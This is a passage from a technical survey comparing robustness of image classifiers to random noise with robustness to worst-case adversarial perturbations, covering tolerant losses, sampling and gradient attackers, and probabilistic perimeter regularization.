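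For a uniform random point in the cross-polytope, the d absolute changes and the unused part of the budget have the same joint distribution as the lengths of the pieces when a stick of length ε is broken at d uniform random points. The mean square of each change is therefore 2ε²/((d + 1)(d + 2)). All three results follow from a general formula for the moments of a coordinate, which appears in a proof by Barthe and colleagues.

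| Ball | Variance of one coordinate | Standard deviation for d = 3,072 | Radius that gives a standard deviation of 4.6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 2ε²/((d + 1)(d + 2)) | 0.00046 ε | 39.4 |
| l_2 | ε²/(d + 2) | 0.018 ε | 1.00 |
| l_infinity | ε²/3 | 0.58 ε | 8/255 |

The last column shows which balls produce equally strong noise per colour value, although the balls themselves are very different sets. The l_1 ball of radius 39.4 contains perturbations that put the whole budget on one colour value, which far exceeds that value's valid range. A random draw from this ball changes a colour value by only 3.3 steps on average, and the largest of the 3,072 changes is typically about 28 steps.

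In high dimension, uniform l_1 noise changes nearly every value a little, so it only weakly resembles salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white and leaves the others unchanged. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) nevertheless describes uniform l_1 noise as sparse and as a model of salt-and-pepper noise. The paper's interpretation of uniform l_infinity noise as rounding error is more convincing, because rounding errors tend to spread evenly between two fixed limits.

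### Random noise and the worst shift of a linear score

A linear classifier with two labels chooses the label by the sign of the score w·x + b. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. The largest change within the ball is ε times the dual norm of w. The dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights for the cube, the Euclidean length of w for the round ball, and the largest absolute weight for the cross-polytope.

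On the cube, an attacker reaches this maximum by moving every value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that high dimension helps the attacker because many small changes add up coherently. Random changes mostly cancel. The coordinates of a uniform point are uncorrelated, because flipping the sign of any one of them leaves the measure unchanged. The standard deviation of w·δ is therefore the standard deviation of one coordinate times the Euclidean length of w.

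Dividing the worst shift by this standard deviation gives the following ratios for d = 3,072:

| Ball | Equal weights | Randomly oriented weights | All weight on one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 39 | about 150 | 2,173 |
| l_2 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| l_infinity | 96 | 77 | 1.7 |

For the round ball the ratio is √(d + 2), regardless of the weights. For the cube with equal weights it is √(3d), which is 96 when d = 3072. The classifier that errs when the average colour value rises by more than 4 steps has equal weights. An attacker can raise the average by 8 steps, which is 96 times its standard deviation under uniform noise.

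The cube also has an exception when a classifier uses only one colour value. The other 3,071 changes are then irrelevant, so the problem is effectively one-dimensional and random noise often comes close to the worst case. In the cross-polytope, random noise usually falls far short of the worst case for such a classifier, because an attacker can apply the whole budget to the one value that matters while random noise spreads it over all of them.

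Franceschi and colleagues prove a general version of this comparison. They define the noise radius as the smallest scale at which uniform noise changes the label with some fixed small probability, and divide it by the distance from the input to the decision boundary. Up to constants that depend only on the chosen probability, this ratio is d^(1/p) times the dual norm of the weight vector w divided by its Euclidean norm. If w is randomly oriented, the ratio grows like √d for p > 1 and like √(d log d) for p = 1.

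They tested the formula on a linear classifier that separates MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 84% accuracy. For each of 1,000 test images, they searched for the radius at which noise caused an error 1.5% of the time. After they fitted a single constant, an estimate based on randomly oriented weights came close to the measured radius for every p they tried. They also extended the theorem to nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, if the decision boundary is nearly flat close to the input.

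### Other measures on the same cube

One possible explanation for the gap is that the uniform measure puts little weight near the corners of the cube, where the worst perturbation of a linear classifier lies. *Soft Separation for Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2026) gives a way to put all the weight on the corners of a general box. It sets each coordinate independently to its upper or lower limit with equal probability, so every perturbation uses the full budget on every coordinate.

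For a linear classifier with equal weights, this reduces the ratio only from 96 to 55. The attacker's best corner can now be drawn, but only with probability 2^(−3,072), about 10⁻⁹²⁵. The table compares this measure with five others on the same cube. The peaked measures draw each value independently from the centre-peaked or the end-peaked density. The block measure divides the picture into 16 squares of 8 × 8 pixels, draws one uniform change for each square, and applies it to all 192 colour values in that square. The last row is the brightness measure.

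| Measure on the cube | Standard deviation of one value | Worst shift divided by standard deviation (equal weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, peaked at zero | 0.41 ε | 136 |
| Independent, uniform | 0.58 ε | 96 |
| Independent, peaked at the limits | 0.71 ε | 78 |
| Random corners | ε | 55 |
| One change per block | 0.58 ε | 6.9 |
| One change for the whole picture | 0.58 ε | 1.7 |

For this classifier, the first four measures differ only in scale. Random corners have the same effect as uniform noise on a cube √3 times as wide, with a limit of about 14 steps instead of 8. If the changes are independent and average zero, the ratio is at least √d, because a change between −ε and ε has a standard deviation of at most ε. The ratio falls below √d for the last two measures because their changes are correlated, even though each value on its own has the same distribution as under uniform noise.

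Whether a given correlation helps depends on the classifier. If the weights sum to zero, for example, a uniform change in brightness does not change the score, and the ratio is infinite.

Moving weight outwards has even less effect in the l_2 ball, because the uniform measure is already concentrated near the boundary. Sampling from the sphere instead changes the ratio from √(d + 2) to √d, or from 55.44 to 55.43 when d = 3072.

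### Two Gaussian classes

Robey and colleagues use the geometry of the l_2 ball to argue that probabilistic robustness requires almost no loss of accuracy in high dimension. In their model, inputs with label +1 follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ, and inputs with label −1 follow one with mean −μ, both with variance 1 in every direction. Label +1 has probability π, and the perturbations are uniform on an l_2 ball of radius ε < ‖μ‖.

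Without perturbations, the most accurate classifier chooses +1 when x·μ > q/2, where q = log((1 − π)/π). Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, had found the best classifier for the worst case. It chooses +1 when

x·μ (1 − ε/‖μ‖) > q/2.

An attacker can move each input by ε towards the other class, so the problem is the same as ordinary classification with each class mean ε closer to the origin.

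Proposition 4.1 of Robey and colleagues covers the tolerant loss. The boundary of a linear classifier is a flat surface, and the part of the ball beyond it is a spherical cap. Let v_ρ be the distance from the centre of the ball to the flat face of a cap that holds a fraction ρ of the volume. If a correctly labelled input is at least v_ρ from the boundary, the cap on the wrong side holds at most ρ of the volume, and the input counts as robust. If it is closer, the cap is too large. For a linear classifier, the tolerant loss is therefore exactly the worst-case loss at radius v_ρ, and the best linear classifier is the one above with v_ρ in place of ε. (One step of the published proof writes ρ for this shift, but the argument needs v_ρ.)

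At ρ = 0 the distance v_ρ is ε, and at ρ = 1/2 it is zero, which gives back the most accurate classifier. In between, one coordinate of a random point in the ball is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation ε/√d, so

v_ρ ≈ ε Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√d,

where Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the standard Gaussian distribution. For any fixed ρ above zero, v_ρ shrinks like 1/√d. So does the cost, which the proposition defines as the lowest tolerant risk of a linear classifier minus the lowest possible standard risk. At ρ = 0 the cost stays constant as d grows.

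If the classes are equally common, with ‖μ‖ = 2 and ε = 1, the lowest standard risk is 2.3% and the lowest worst-case risk is 15.9%. With ρ = 0.01, the lowest tolerant risk is 5.5% in 30 dimensions and 2.5% in 3,072. Because q = 0, the same classifier is optimal in each case, so minimizing worst-case risk doesn't reduce accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Dobriban and colleagues show that it does when the classes are unequal. If 90% of inputs instead have label +1, the best worst-case classifier has an error rate of 1.9% on unperturbed inputs, compared with 1.2% for the most accurate classifier, and it mislabels 18% of the rarer class instead of 7%. The best tolerant linear classifier at ρ = 0.01 and d = 3,072 has almost the same error rate as the most accurate one.

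Robey and colleagues find the same pattern in linear regression with Gaussian inputs and squared loss. An attacker can shift the prediction by ε times the length of the coefficient vector, but all but a fraction ρ of random perturbations shift it in the harmful direction by at most O(1/√d).

Whether the loss of accuracy vanishes in high dimension depends on how the ball grows with d. In an ℓ₂ ball of fixed radius, the noise on each coordinate shrinks as d rises. In an ℓ∞ ball (a cube) of fixed radius ε, it keeps a standard deviation of ε/√3. For a classifier that spreads its weight over many coordinates, v_ρ is then about Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) ε/√3 in high dimension, and the loss of accuracy does not shrink if ‖μ‖ stays the same. The gap between random noise and the worst case still grows like √d, but on the cube this is because the attacker gets stronger.

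### The tolerance as a smaller radius

The same formula also shows that withstanding most perturbations is a weak requirement in worst-case terms, which is why it is easy to meet. At ρ = 0.01 and d = 3,072, v_ρ is about 0.042 ε. Requiring a linear classifier to withstand 99% of the perturbations in the ball is therefore the same as requiring it to withstand every perturbation up to 4.2% of the radius. If the radius is 0.5, an attacker restricted to 4.2% of it could change a single colour value by about five steps and nothing else.

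Stricter tolerances raise this fraction very slowly:

| Tolerance ρ | Equivalent worst-case radius for a linear classifier (l_2, d = 3,072) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% of ε |
| 0.01 | 4.2% of ε |
| 10⁻⁶ | 8.6% of ε |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 11% of ε |
| 10⁻¹⁹⁴ | 50% of ε |
| 0 | 100% of ε |

Robey and colleagues describe the jump in cost at ρ = 0 as a phase transition, but it is a jump only in the limit of infinite dimension. For d = 3,072, the equivalent radius rises continuously to ε as ρ falls to 0, though most of the rise happens at tolerances too small to test by sampling. Checking even ρ = 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 30 billion random perturbations of each image without an error.

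On the cube, the equivalent radius depends on the weights and the measure as well as on ρ. For ρ = 0.01 and equal weights, it is 2.4% of ε under the uniform measure and 4.2% under random corners. It is 33% if all values in a block share one change, and 98% if the whole picture does. It is also 98% under the uniform measure for a classifier that uses only one colour value.

The equivalence holds only for linear classifiers. The classifier that is wrong everywhere within 0.99 ε passes at ρ = 0.01 but has no worst-case robustness at any radius. Robey and colleagues accordingly prove their classifier's optimality only among linear classifiers, so a nonlinear one might achieve a lower tolerant risk in the same Gaussian model.

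## What robustness to random noise says about an attacker

Raman and colleagues introduce the perturbation measure as a way to describe an attacker, though it can also describe a noise source. They suspect that an adversary who searches the whole set is "too strong and unnatural", especially in high dimension. Their lazy adversary draws one function g from the measure μ and passes on g(x), whether or not it is harmful. This adversary's chance of success at an input is the failure probability F.

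The model favours the defender in two ways: the adversary gets only one draw, and the learner chooses the measure he draws from.

### Repeated sampling

An attacker who can see whether an attempt worked can keep trying until one does. If each independent draw succeeds with probability F, the probability of at least one success in N draws is 1 − (1 − F)^N.

| Failure probability F | Chance of success in 100 tries | Tries needed for a 99% chance |
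|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.4% | 90 |
| 0.01 | 63% | 459 |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01% | 4.6 million |

A picture with F = 0.01 meets a tolerance of ρ = 0.01, but an attacker who makes 459 random tries has a 99% chance of breaking it. A tolerance therefore protects against an attacker only if the number of tries is limited. If the attacker's chance of success over N tries must stay below a small number s, F can be at most about s/N. For a 1% chance over a million tries, F can be at most about 10⁻⁸, and confirming this by sampling would take about 300 million error-free draws per picture.

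With ρ = 1/N, the ramp loss, min(F/ρ, 1), is an upper bound on the probability that an attacker succeeds within N random tries. That probability is 1 − (1 − F)^N, which is never more than NF. For F = 0.001 and N = 100, the ramp loss is 0.1 and the true probability is 0.095. CVaR gives the same kind of bound for other losses. The most harmful of N draws from μ has a density at most N times that of μ, so its mean loss is at most the CVaR at ρ = 1/N.

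Some systems limit attempts, such as a phone that locks after five failed face scans. But an attacker with his own copy of the model can sample in private, limited only by computing time. He also needs to succeed only once, because a deterministic classifier makes the same mistake every time it receives the same file, so he can reuse the harmful file.

An attacker can also choose which image to attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per colour value (about 25 of the 255 steps). Under the same noise, about 40% of the test images had at least a 0.001 probability of being misclassified. A few thousand random tries would probably produce an error on any one of these images, although the noise would be plainly visible.

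### Attackers who search

An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a small change in each colour value on the loss. The standard search, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and moves the result back into the perturbation set if it falls outside.

Uniform noise almost never fools the classifier that errs when the average colour value rises by more than 4 steps, but a single gradient step fools it because it can raise every value by 8.

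An attacker can also combine sampling and searching. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) describes an attacker who draws from a density proportional to e^(cL) times a Gaussian density around the picture, where L is the cross-entropy of the perturbed copy and c is a positive constant. The attacker samples with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient steps. The factor e^(cL) is the same weighting as in the tilted loss. In the earlier example with four loss values, the harmful perturbations have a total probability of 4% under μ but about 97% after tilting with c = 1, so one draw is almost always enough to find one.

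This attacker's perturbations also follow a probability measure, but that measure depends on the input and the trained classifier, so the defender cannot fix it in advance. The paper nevertheless evaluates classifiers by their accuracy under the untilted Gaussian and equates higher accuracy with greater "intrinsic security", which is right only for an attacker who draws one perturbation from that Gaussian without regard to the input or the classifier.

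Even a little information about the gradient helps an attacker a lot. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied what they call semi-random noise, where the attacker finds the shortest perturbation that changes the label within a randomly chosen subspace of dimension m. If m = 1, the attacker can only move along a random line, and if m equals the input dimension d, the attack is the usual worst-case one.

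Let r be the Euclidean distance from the input to the nearest error. For a linear classifier, if the attacker can only perturb the input within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, the shortest perturbation that causes an error has a length of about √(d/m) · r. This is because the projection of the weight vector onto the subspace is typically about √(m/d) times as long as the full vector, and the required perturbation length is inversely proportional to the length of that projection.

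If m is 1% of d, or 31 of 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 picture, the attack is only ten times as long as the best possible one. If the classifier is linear and the system reveals its score, an attacker can measure how the score changes along 31 random perpendicular directions and combine the results. This takes 32 queries, including one for the original picture. Trying random perturbations of the same length instead would take about 70 million queries on average.

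Fawzi and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve little. They measure curvature with balls that touch the boundary from either side without crossing it. If balls of radius R fit at every point of the boundary, the curvature is at most 1/R. The theorem applies only when R is at least 5d/m times the distance r to the nearest error, and R must be larger still when m is small. With d = 3,072, R must be at least 500 times r for m = 31 and more than 15,000 times r for m = 1.

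They did not measure this curvature directly, which is difficult in high dimension, but they tested the prediction. On four image classifiers of the time, with subspaces from a quarter to a hundredth of the full dimension, the average attack length was within 10% of √(d/m) · r. They also tried a non-random subspace made of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various positions and sizes. A combination of these words, too faint to see, made a network label a picture "pineapple". So limiting an attacker to certain patterns may not protect a classifier.

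### From an attack distance to a noise level

The theory also predicts noise robustness from the distance to the nearest error. Franceschi and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers with typical weights and uniform noise on l_p balls with p > 1, noise robustness is about √d times that distance.

For nonlinear classifiers, a condition that also allows a jagged boundary replaces the curvature condition. Near its closest point to the input, the boundary must lie between two parallel planes, whose distances from the input are 1 − γ and 1 + γ times the distance to that point. The linear bounds then loosen by the same factors, so γ = 0.2 loosens each bound by 20%. The planes must enclose the boundary as far out as the noise reaches, which is again about √d times the distance to the nearest error, so a boundary that is flat only close to the input does not meet the condition.

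The constant they fitted on a linear MNIST classifier also gave close estimates for VGG-19, a deep network, on 200 ImageNet photographs, for every p they tried. They then treated the rounding of colour values as uniform l_infinity noise and predicted how coarse it could be before VGG-19 changed its label. The predictions agreed well with measurements on 8,000 images, and most images kept their label with only 3 bits.

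Their result for Gaussian noise puts the ratio between the noise level and the worst-case distance at about ‖w‖/‖√Σ w‖, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, scaled so that the variances add up to 1. Noise with equal variance in every direction gives √d. If all the variance lies along the weight vector w, the ratio is about 1, and the noise can be as harmful as an attack.

The researchers tested unequal variances by adding noise only to nearly white pixels in 30,000 ImageNet images. Most ratios were between half and twice √d, but the ratios for some images with many white pixels exceeded the upper limit. The researchers suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so their positions are not independent of the direction the network is sensitive to.

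### From a noise error rate to the nearest error

Ford and colleagues go in the other direction and ask what errors in noise reveal about attacks. For a linear classifier and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the distance to the nearest error is

r = −σ Φ⁻¹(F),

which is the relation behind the equivalent radius of a tolerance. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, r is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 away from the original, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than the noise that revealed it.

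For a classifier with a boundary of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a similar bound, but measured from a noisy copy instead of the original picture. If F is below 1/2, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(F) of an error. This is because, among all regions with the same Gaussian probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when expanded by a given distance in every direction. Expanding a half-space of probability F by −σ Φ⁻¹(F) raises its probability to exactly 1/2, so expanding any other error region of probability F by the same distance raises its probability to at least 1/2.

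The bound does not carry over to the original picture. Here are three possible error regions, each with an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions:

| Error region | Distance from the original to the nearest error | Median distance from a noisy copy to an error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything beyond a flat boundary | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Everything outside a ball centred on the picture | 5.71 | 0.17 |
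| Everything beyond a flat boundary, plus a small ball of radius 0.1 centred 0.15 from the picture | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The second row is the most favourable case for the original picture. Since 99% of noisy copies lie within 5.71 of the picture, any classifier with a 1% error rate on them must have an error no further away than that. This limit falls to 0.23 only if the classifier's boundary is nearly flat.

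The third row shows why no error rate gives a lower limit on the distance to the nearest error. Noise lands in the small ball with probability below 10⁻³⁴⁰⁰, so the ball has no measurable effect on the error rate, but a search may well find it. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with a flat boundary and very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away.

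In their experiments, trained networks mostly resembled the first row. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, they compared the noise level that caused 1% errors with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find, and most results were close to the linear formula. PGD may miss closer errors, so the true distances could be shorter. The agreement was looser on single pictures. Noise with σ = 0.08 made one network label a picture of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, from which the formula estimates that the nearest such error is at distance 0.246. A search for a chosen wrong label found an error at 0.189, but a search that accepted any wrong label found one at 0.024. The 0.1% rate includes only "miniature poodle" errors, so it can't be used to estimate how close other errors are.

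A classifier that withstands every perturbation in a set has a failure probability of zero under every measure on that set, but it can still fail under noise that leaves the set. Ford and colleagues tested an MNIST network that adversarial training had made robust to small l_infinity perturbations. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78%, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. When random pixels turned black, its accuracy was 28%, compared with 81% for the ordinary network. The robust network seems to have learned to threshold its input, which removes small changes to each pixel but not large ones.

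### Natural noise

If the perturbations come from a noise source, rare error regions matter little, because noise reaches them only by chance. A camera that takes 30 frames a second takes about 950 million a year. With independent noise in each frame and a failure probability of 10⁻¹², it would make one noise-related error about every 1,000 years on average. A million such cameras would make about 950 a year, so the acceptable probability depends on the number of exposures here too. *PRBench*, a benchmark by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), argues for measuring the probability of error because many applications only need it to stay below an acceptable threshold.

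In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) offer a simple test for this setting. They add Gaussian noise to the numeric inputs, compute the mean squared error over the test set, and repeat. Their robustness measure is the smallest bound that holds for this error 95% of the time. For classifiers, they use the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The method needs only the network's outputs.

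They plot the bound against the noise level across five small data sets and fit an S-shaped curve. On MNIST, with noise on every pixel, the bound is twice the noise-free error when σ, measured relative to the normal variation of the inputs, is about 0.15.

The test involves no attacker, so its results do not show that an attack would fail. The 95% refers to an average over the whole test set, which a few very fragile pictures may hardly affect. The slow initial rise does not rule out a successful attack either. Levene and Harris attribute it to noise so small that the network is almost linear within its range. But in a linear region with 784 equally noisy pixels, a perturbation along the gradient changes the output by 28 times the standard deviation of the change caused by random noise of the same length.

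### The security objection and the replies

Ford and colleagues conclude that errors on corrupted images "already imply that our models are not secure". This is a good reason to test with noise, but we learn about security only when a model fails the test. They also show that a noise test can expose a bad defence. Several published defences had only made gradients useless to PGD, so its search for errors failed while the errors remained. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A noise test needs no gradients and little compute, whereas computing the exact distance to the nearest error is NP-hard.

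Defenders of a noise measure can reply that an error is a security problem only if an attacker can find it. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) separates the question of whether errors exist within the perturbation budget from whether a particular procedure can reach them. A model may have many errors that a given attack does not reach efficiently. The distinction is sound, but it does not justify the uniform measure as a default. F measures what a sampler can reach, and the linear example with 32 queries shows that a little extra access makes F irrelevant. The reply works best when the defender can say what the attacker sees and how often he can try.

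Another reply is to let the defender add the noise. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) argues that errors are rare near an input, so unpredictable noise will probably make a prepared attack fail. It estimates the attacker's chance of success by modelling the set of errors as a sphere.

Rarity alone does not protect the classifier, however, because the shape of the error region matters more. If noise causes errors at a rate F around the original picture, an attack of length a can raise that rate to as much as

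Φ(Φ⁻¹(F) + a/σ),

and a flat boundary reaches this limit. With F = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, an attack of length 0.5 can raise the error rate from 1% to 99.6%, even though the defender's noise is eleven times as long as the attack. The attacker simply goes a little further past the boundary than the noise is likely to push the picture back.

By the same formula, no attack shorter than 0.23 can raise the error rate above 50%, whatever the shape of the error region. A defender who classifies enough noisy copies and takes a majority vote will therefore still get the right answer. This guarantee applies only to the vote, and the underlying classifier may still have errors much closer to the picture.

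Training may reduce the need to choose between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks. In most of *PRBench*'s comparisons, adversarial training also improved robustness to noise, while methods designed for noise left models somewhat less robust to attacks.

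## Which classifiers minimize a measure-based loss

The tolerant loss depends only on the failure probability, and the uniform measure assigns zero probability to the unperturbed input. A classifier can therefore mislabel every clean input in a data set and still have a tolerant risk of zero. Bungert and colleagues call such solutions pathological and propose a modified loss that penalizes them.

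### A misclassified centre

Their picture has two data points in the plane, one red and one blue. One classifier separates them with a simple boundary. Another has almost the same boundary, but a thin spike of its red region covers the blue point. Suppose the perturbations are uniform on a disc of radius ε around each data point, and the spike narrows from a width of 0.3ε at the edge of the blue point's disc to a tip just past the centre. The spike then covers about 4.8% of the disc. At a tolerance of 0.05, the blue point has a loss of 0 although the second classifier labels it red, and both classifiers have the lowest possible risk.

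This mistake cannot occur with the worst-case loss if the perturbation set contains δ = 0. The supremum over the set is then at least the loss at the clean input, so the worst-case risk is never below the standard risk. A measure rules out the mistake only if it puts weight greater than ρ on the unperturbed input.

The repair is to charge an input if the classifier gets it wrong or if its failure probability is too high:

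max{ 1{h(x) ≠ y}, 1{F(x, y) > ρ} }.

The blue point under the spike now has a loss of 1. If the measure puts no weight outside the perturbation set, every classifier's repaired risk lies between its original tolerant risk and its worst-case risk.

### The penalty on the boundary

An input can incur the repaired loss in two ways that never overlap: the classifier mislabels it, or the classifier labels it correctly but too many of its perturbed copies are wrong. The risk therefore splits into the standard risk plus a second term. With two labels, let A be the set of inputs that the classifier labels 1, Aᶜ the rest, and m_x the measure on the perturbed copies of x. Let P₀ and P₁ be the parts of the data distribution with labels 0 and 1. The second term is

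Per(A) = P₀({x in Aᶜ : m_x(A) > ρ}) + P₁({x in A : m_x(Aᶜ) > ρ}).

Bungert and colleagues call this penalty the probabilistic perimeter, the share of the data that the classifier gets right but is too close to its decision boundary. If the boundary is flat and the measure is uniform on a Euclidean ball, "too close" means closer than v_ρ, the distance at which the cap beyond the boundary contains a fraction ρ of the ball's volume. The penalty is then the share of the data that is correctly labelled and lies within v_ρ of the boundary on either side.

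This split follows *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021), which rewrites the worst-case risk as standard risk plus a perimeter of the same kind, with a strip of width ε. Both training problems are therefore equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on long boundaries through regions where the data is dense.

The hard threshold at ρ is only one possible penalty. For a general function Ψ from [0, 1] to [0, 1], the perimeter becomes

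Per_Ψ(A) = ∫ over Aᶜ of Ψ(m_x(A)) dP₀ + ∫ over A of Ψ(m_x(Aᶜ)) dP₁.

The ramp, Ψ(t) = min(t/ρ, 1), corresponds to replacing the threshold with CVaR. If Ψ is concave and non-decreasing with Ψ(0) = 0, then the penalty, like ordinary boundary length, is zero when the classifier gives every input the same label. It is also submodular like boundary length, meaning Per(A ∪ B) + Per(A ∩ B) ≤ Per(A) + Per(B).

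The repair also changes what happens at large ρ. Once the ramp's parameter ρ exceeds 1, the penalty is at most 1/ρ, so it vanishes as ρ grows and leaves the standard risk. The original ramp risk has no term for misclassified inputs, so it goes to zero for every classifier. Robey and colleagues wanted a family of losses that balances nominal and adversarial performance, and of the two ramps, only the repaired one connects the standard risk to the worst case.

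### Existence of minimizers

A risk can have an infimum that no classifier attains. The usual way to rule this out is to take a sequence of classifiers whose risks approach the infimum, find a limit, and show that the limit attains it. But the limit may not label every input 0 or 1. For example, if the classifiers divide a region into ever finer stripes, half labeled 0 and half labeled 1, the limit is 0.5 throughout the region. This limit is a soft classifier, a function u that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1.

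Bungert and colleagues get around this in three steps for every concave, non-decreasing Ψ:

1. They extend the risk to soft classifiers in such a way that a soft minimizer u exists. Its risk is at most that of any ordinary (hard) classifier, since hard classifiers are a special case.
2. They cut u at a level t to get a hard classifier, which gives label 1 wherever u is at least t. Because Ψ is concave, Jensen's inequality shows that the average risk of these classifiers, over all t between 0 and 1, is at most the risk of u.
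3. No hard classifier can have a risk below the lowest hard value, yet the average over t does not exceed that value. So almost every t gives a minimizer.

This covers the ramp, with or without the repair, and places no restriction on the data distribution. It does not cover the hard threshold, which is not concave.

An example of what goes wrong uses two equally likely data points, red and blue, whose ε-balls overlap. The paper specifies only that ρ is 0.9 times the overlap's share of each ball, so suppose that share is 20% and ρ is 0.18. If a classifier divides the overlap evenly between the labels, in stripes of any width, each point has a failure probability of 0.10, which is below ρ, and the risk is zero. As the stripes get finer, the classifiers approach u = 0.5 on the overlap. Thresholding u at any level gives the whole overlap to one label, so the other point fails because its failure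 probability is 0.20, which is above ρ.

| How the overlap is labelled | Failure probabilities | Risk, hard threshold | Risk, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half red, half blue, in stripes | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0 | 0.56 |
| All one label | 0 and 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ramp loss favors the clean division because its penalty is concave, so two moderate failure probabilities add at least as much loss as a single one equal to their sum. The hard-threshold loss is lower when the errors are spread so that no point's failure probability exceeds the limit.

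Minimizers exist in this example, since every striped classifier is one, but the method of proof fails. Whether minimizers exist for general data remains open.

For soft classifiers, a minimizer exists for every lower semicontinuous Ψ, including the hard threshold, if the class of permitted classifiers is closed under the kind of limit described above. Neural networks with continuous activation functions and bounded weights form such a class. The bound is necessary because tanh(wx) approaches a step function as w grows, and the step function is not a network of the same kind. Hard linear classifiers also form such a class when the data and the perturbation measures have densities, so a minimizer exists among them even when Ψ is the hard threshold.

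A soft minimizer is less useful if the system must choose a label. In the overlap example, u = 0.5 has zero risk under the hard threshold, but any rule that assigns 0.5 a fixed label makes one of the two data points fail.

### How the measure weights the boundary

When ε is small, every smooth boundary looks flat at the scale of the noise, and the penalty shrinks in proportion to ε. Bungert and colleagues prove that, for a fixed classifier with a smooth, bounded decision boundary and data with continuous densities, Per_Ψ(A)/ε approaches the integral along the boundary of

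σ₀ · (density of label 0) + σ₁ · (density of label 1).

The measure enters only through the weights σ₀ and σ₁. Each has the form

σ = ∫ from 0 to 1 of Ψ(probability that the noise moves the input by at least tε towards the boundary) dt.

For the uniform measure on a Euclidean ball, both weights equal the same constant everywhere. With the hard threshold this constant is v_ρ/ε, the equivalent worst-case radius of a linear classifier as a fraction of ε. In 3,072 dimensions it takes these values:

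| ρ | Hard threshold | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.007 |

Bungert and colleagues conclude that for very small budgets, probabilistic and adversarial training have the same regularizing effect. Both penalize the same boundary length, but at ρ = 0.01 the probabilistic penalty is only about a twentieth as strong. When ρ is 1/2 or more, the hard threshold has no effect in this limit, because a correctly labelled input near a flat boundary never has more than half of its perturbations on the wrong side. The ramp still applies a small penalty for these values of ρ.

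If the measure is not rotationally symmetric, the weight on the boundary depends on the boundary's direction. Suppose the noise in the plane is uniform on an ellipse with half-axes ε horizontally and 0.2 ε vertically. Under the ramp, a vertical boundary then adds five times as much loss per unit of length as a horizontal one through equally dense data, so the trained classifier should be more likely to have long horizontal boundaries than long vertical ones. A designer who knows the direction of the noise can build it into the classifier this way, but a wrong guess would bend the boundary the wrong way.

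The limit describes the penalty for one fixed classifier, but not which classifiers training selects. For the worst case, *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2022) proves that, under a regularity condition, adversarial training with a shrinking radius selects a classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter among those with the lowest standard risk. The corresponding proof for the probabilistic perimeter is only half complete.

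More is known when there is only one Bayes classifier, meaning one with the lowest possible standard risk. In *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Morris and Murray (2024) prove that any minimizers of the repaired loss with a hard threshold approach the Bayes classifier as ε goes to zero, apart from differences on null sets. The convergence is in Hausdorff distance, which is small only if every point of each classifier's decision region lies close to the other's region. However, it has not been proved that minimizers exist for the hard threshold. They do exist for the ramp, but the convergence argument does not extend to general penalties Ψ, and the ramp has no such theorem.

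Their bound on the distance is also very weak in high dimension, since it shrinks like ε^(1/(d+2)). For d = 3,072, halving the bound requires a radius about 10⁹²⁵ times smaller. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) improve the rate to √ε in any dimension, or to ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth enough. This theorem covers only worst-case training.

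### When small tolerances lead to adversarial training

As ρ goes to zero at a fixed radius, the lowest ramp risk approaches the lowest worst-case risk under mild conditions, which the uniform measure on a Euclidean ball meets. The classifiers that minimize the ramp risk need not approach ones that minimize the worst-case risk. In the earlier example, ε = 1 and the data points 0, 0.8 and 2.2 have labels 0, 0 and 1 and probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. Giving label 1 to the single point 0.8 as well as to the interval from 1.2 to 3.2 doesn't change the ramp risk under the uniform measure, but it lets an attacker cause a misclassification by moving 0 to 0.8.

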